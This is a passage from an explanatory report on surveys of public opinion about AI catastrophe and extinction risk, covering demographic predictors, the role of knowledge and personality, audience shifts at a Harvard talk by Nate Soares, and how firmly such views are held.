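| Ambivalents | 42% | 65% | 70% | 69% |
| Sceptics, who expected little good or harm | 11% | Low | 8% | 28% |

Most people who expected humans to lose control of AI also worried about AI's effects on jobs and democracy. This fits poorly with the charge that fear of catastrophe distracts people from AI's other harms.

Education was the strongest predictor of which group a person belonged to. The odds of being an optimist rather than an ambivalent were 1.69 times as high for people with some education beyond secondary school. If the less educated people in these two groups were split evenly, about 63 per cent of the more educated would be optimists. This difference is modest, and the difference in how many expect uncontrollable superintelligence is smaller still, because some optimists expect it and a third of ambivalents don't. At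 the rates in the table, about 38 per cent of the less educated and 31 per cent of the more educated would expect it.

Men had 1.49 times higher odds than women of being ambivalent instead of optimistic, which conflicts with the usual finding that men are keener on AI. Older people had 1.64 times higher odds than younger people of being optimistic instead of ambivalent, though the overall effect of age narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, however, older people expected it slightly sooner. The correlation was −0.19, so age accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the dates they expected.

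### Whether people who know more worry less

In the Swedish survey, people who said they had good knowledge of AI had 2.78 times higher odds of being optimists than sceptics. But the difference between optimists and ambivalents was small (an odds ratio of 1.25) and could easily have been due to chance. People who think they know a lot about AI are therefore more likely to expect it to change the world, but not clearly less likely to fear the change.

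Experience with AI is more strongly linked to general attitudes. In the Annenberg survey of 1,320 adults, 54 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month thought AI would be bad for the United States, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. This gap is larger than the differences by age or party. Among non-users, 47 per cent said they had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 9 per cent of heavy users.

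Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Changes since the earlier round of the survey are weak evidence of avoidance. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent, and the share of those non-users who expected harm rose from 46 to 54 per cent. This would happen if some critics had stopped using AI, but the groups of non-users are small enough that chance could explain much of the second change.

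Knowledge seems to reduce the expectation of an AI catastrophe less than it reduces the expectation that AI will be bad for the country, and it may not reduce the expectation of catastrophe at all. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 43 per cent of people who had worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, slightly more than the 41 per cent of all respondents. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who scored high on knowledge of AI were more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop it. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had an interest in this result, but the result would be surprising if fear came mainly from ignorance.

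Ignorance can also make people more enthusiastic about AI. In 2025 the marketing scholars Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who understood AI less were typically more willing to use it, because it seemed magical to them. This seems to conflict with the Annenberg result, in which the people who had heard least about AI were the most negative. But people can hear a lot about AI, and even use a chatbot heavily, without understanding how it works. Someone who finds AI magical might also be more willing both to use it and to believe that it could take over the world.

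### Anxiety and loneliness

Personality might explain more than demographics do. In June 2023 the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano recruited 402 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned some of them to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes, then gave everyone questionnaires about AI, personality and social life.

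*Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were agreeable, socially confident or familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale effects more favourably, while those who were neurotic or lonely tended to view them less favourably.

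Hedrih gives the direction of these links but not their size. In a sample of 402, a correlation of only 0.1 would be statistically significant, but it would explain just 1 per cent of the variation between people. He also doesn't say whether talking to a chatbot changed anyone's views, though this part of the study could best show a cause because it used random assignment.

The study measured favourable and unfavourable views of AI in general, so it can't show that anxious people are more likely to predict extinction. Anxious people plausibly do worry more about AI, since they worry more about most things.

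On this evidence, people who expect AI to end in catastrophe don't fit a demographic profile. Harris voters worry somewhat more than Trump voters in the United States, and in Sweden people with less education are somewhat more pessimistic. But every group contains many people who worry and many who don't, and the differences between groups are mostly too small to predict a person's view from their demographics. Sex, income and use of AI predict whether someone likes AI better than they predict whether someone expects it to destroy humanity.

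### A lecture at Harvard

The audience at a public talk about AI risk looks very different from the general public. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing the subject with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

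About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 answered surveys both before and after it. Before the talk, they gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. Afterwards, the average was 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

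The people who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Someone worried about AI could say the newcomers had finally heard the argument. A sceptic could say they were easy to persuade because they didn't know the objections, and could point to the two self-described experts who became less worried, though two people are too few to prove much. To compare the two explanations, the organisers could have given another audience a talk by a sceptic such as LeCun. If those newcomers had become less worried to the same degree, the change would mainly show that newcomers tend to follow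 the speaker.

The size of the change is also uncertain. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated the averages from the middle of each range, so someone who moved from 59 to 61 per cent would count as having moved 20 points. Some may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody asked them again weeks later, as Gates did with researchers.

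The audience isn't representative of the public, because its members chose to attend an evening talk on why superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70 per cent of the 1,001 voters in a national YouGov poll in July 2023. Nearly half of the audience said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts.

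This selection also limits what the survey shows about knowledge. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments had no clear link to their estimates, which seems to count against both charges of ignorance. But newcomers who thought the idea ridiculous probably didn't come, so those who did may have been unusually worried for people who knew so little.

### How firmly people hold the view

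People's general outlook on AI is fairly stable. Annenberg surveyed most of the same people in both rounds, about four months apart. Their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between rounds, close to the 0.66 for how often they used AI. The survey didn't ask about extinction.

Expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to make people hardly any more likely to treat it as an important political issue. The Argument reports that 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, and that 25 per cent thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. The remaining 2 per cent or so, roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, did rank it that highly. Among everyone else, about one in 18 did.

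Some of these voters may think politicians can't prevent extinction, or expect it only in the distant future. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see the effects in their own lives. It is also easy to tell a pollster that extinction is likely, since the answer doesn't commit anyone to anything.

People favour caution when polled about AI. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue it. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. But people can support such rules without believing AI will cause extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that distrust is reason enough to want independent checks.

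Jain thinks weakly held opinions about AI could become strong as suddenly as opinions about abortion did, if some of the harms that people now describe to pollsters actually happened. Polls had shown that Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but not how badly the issue would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court ended that right.
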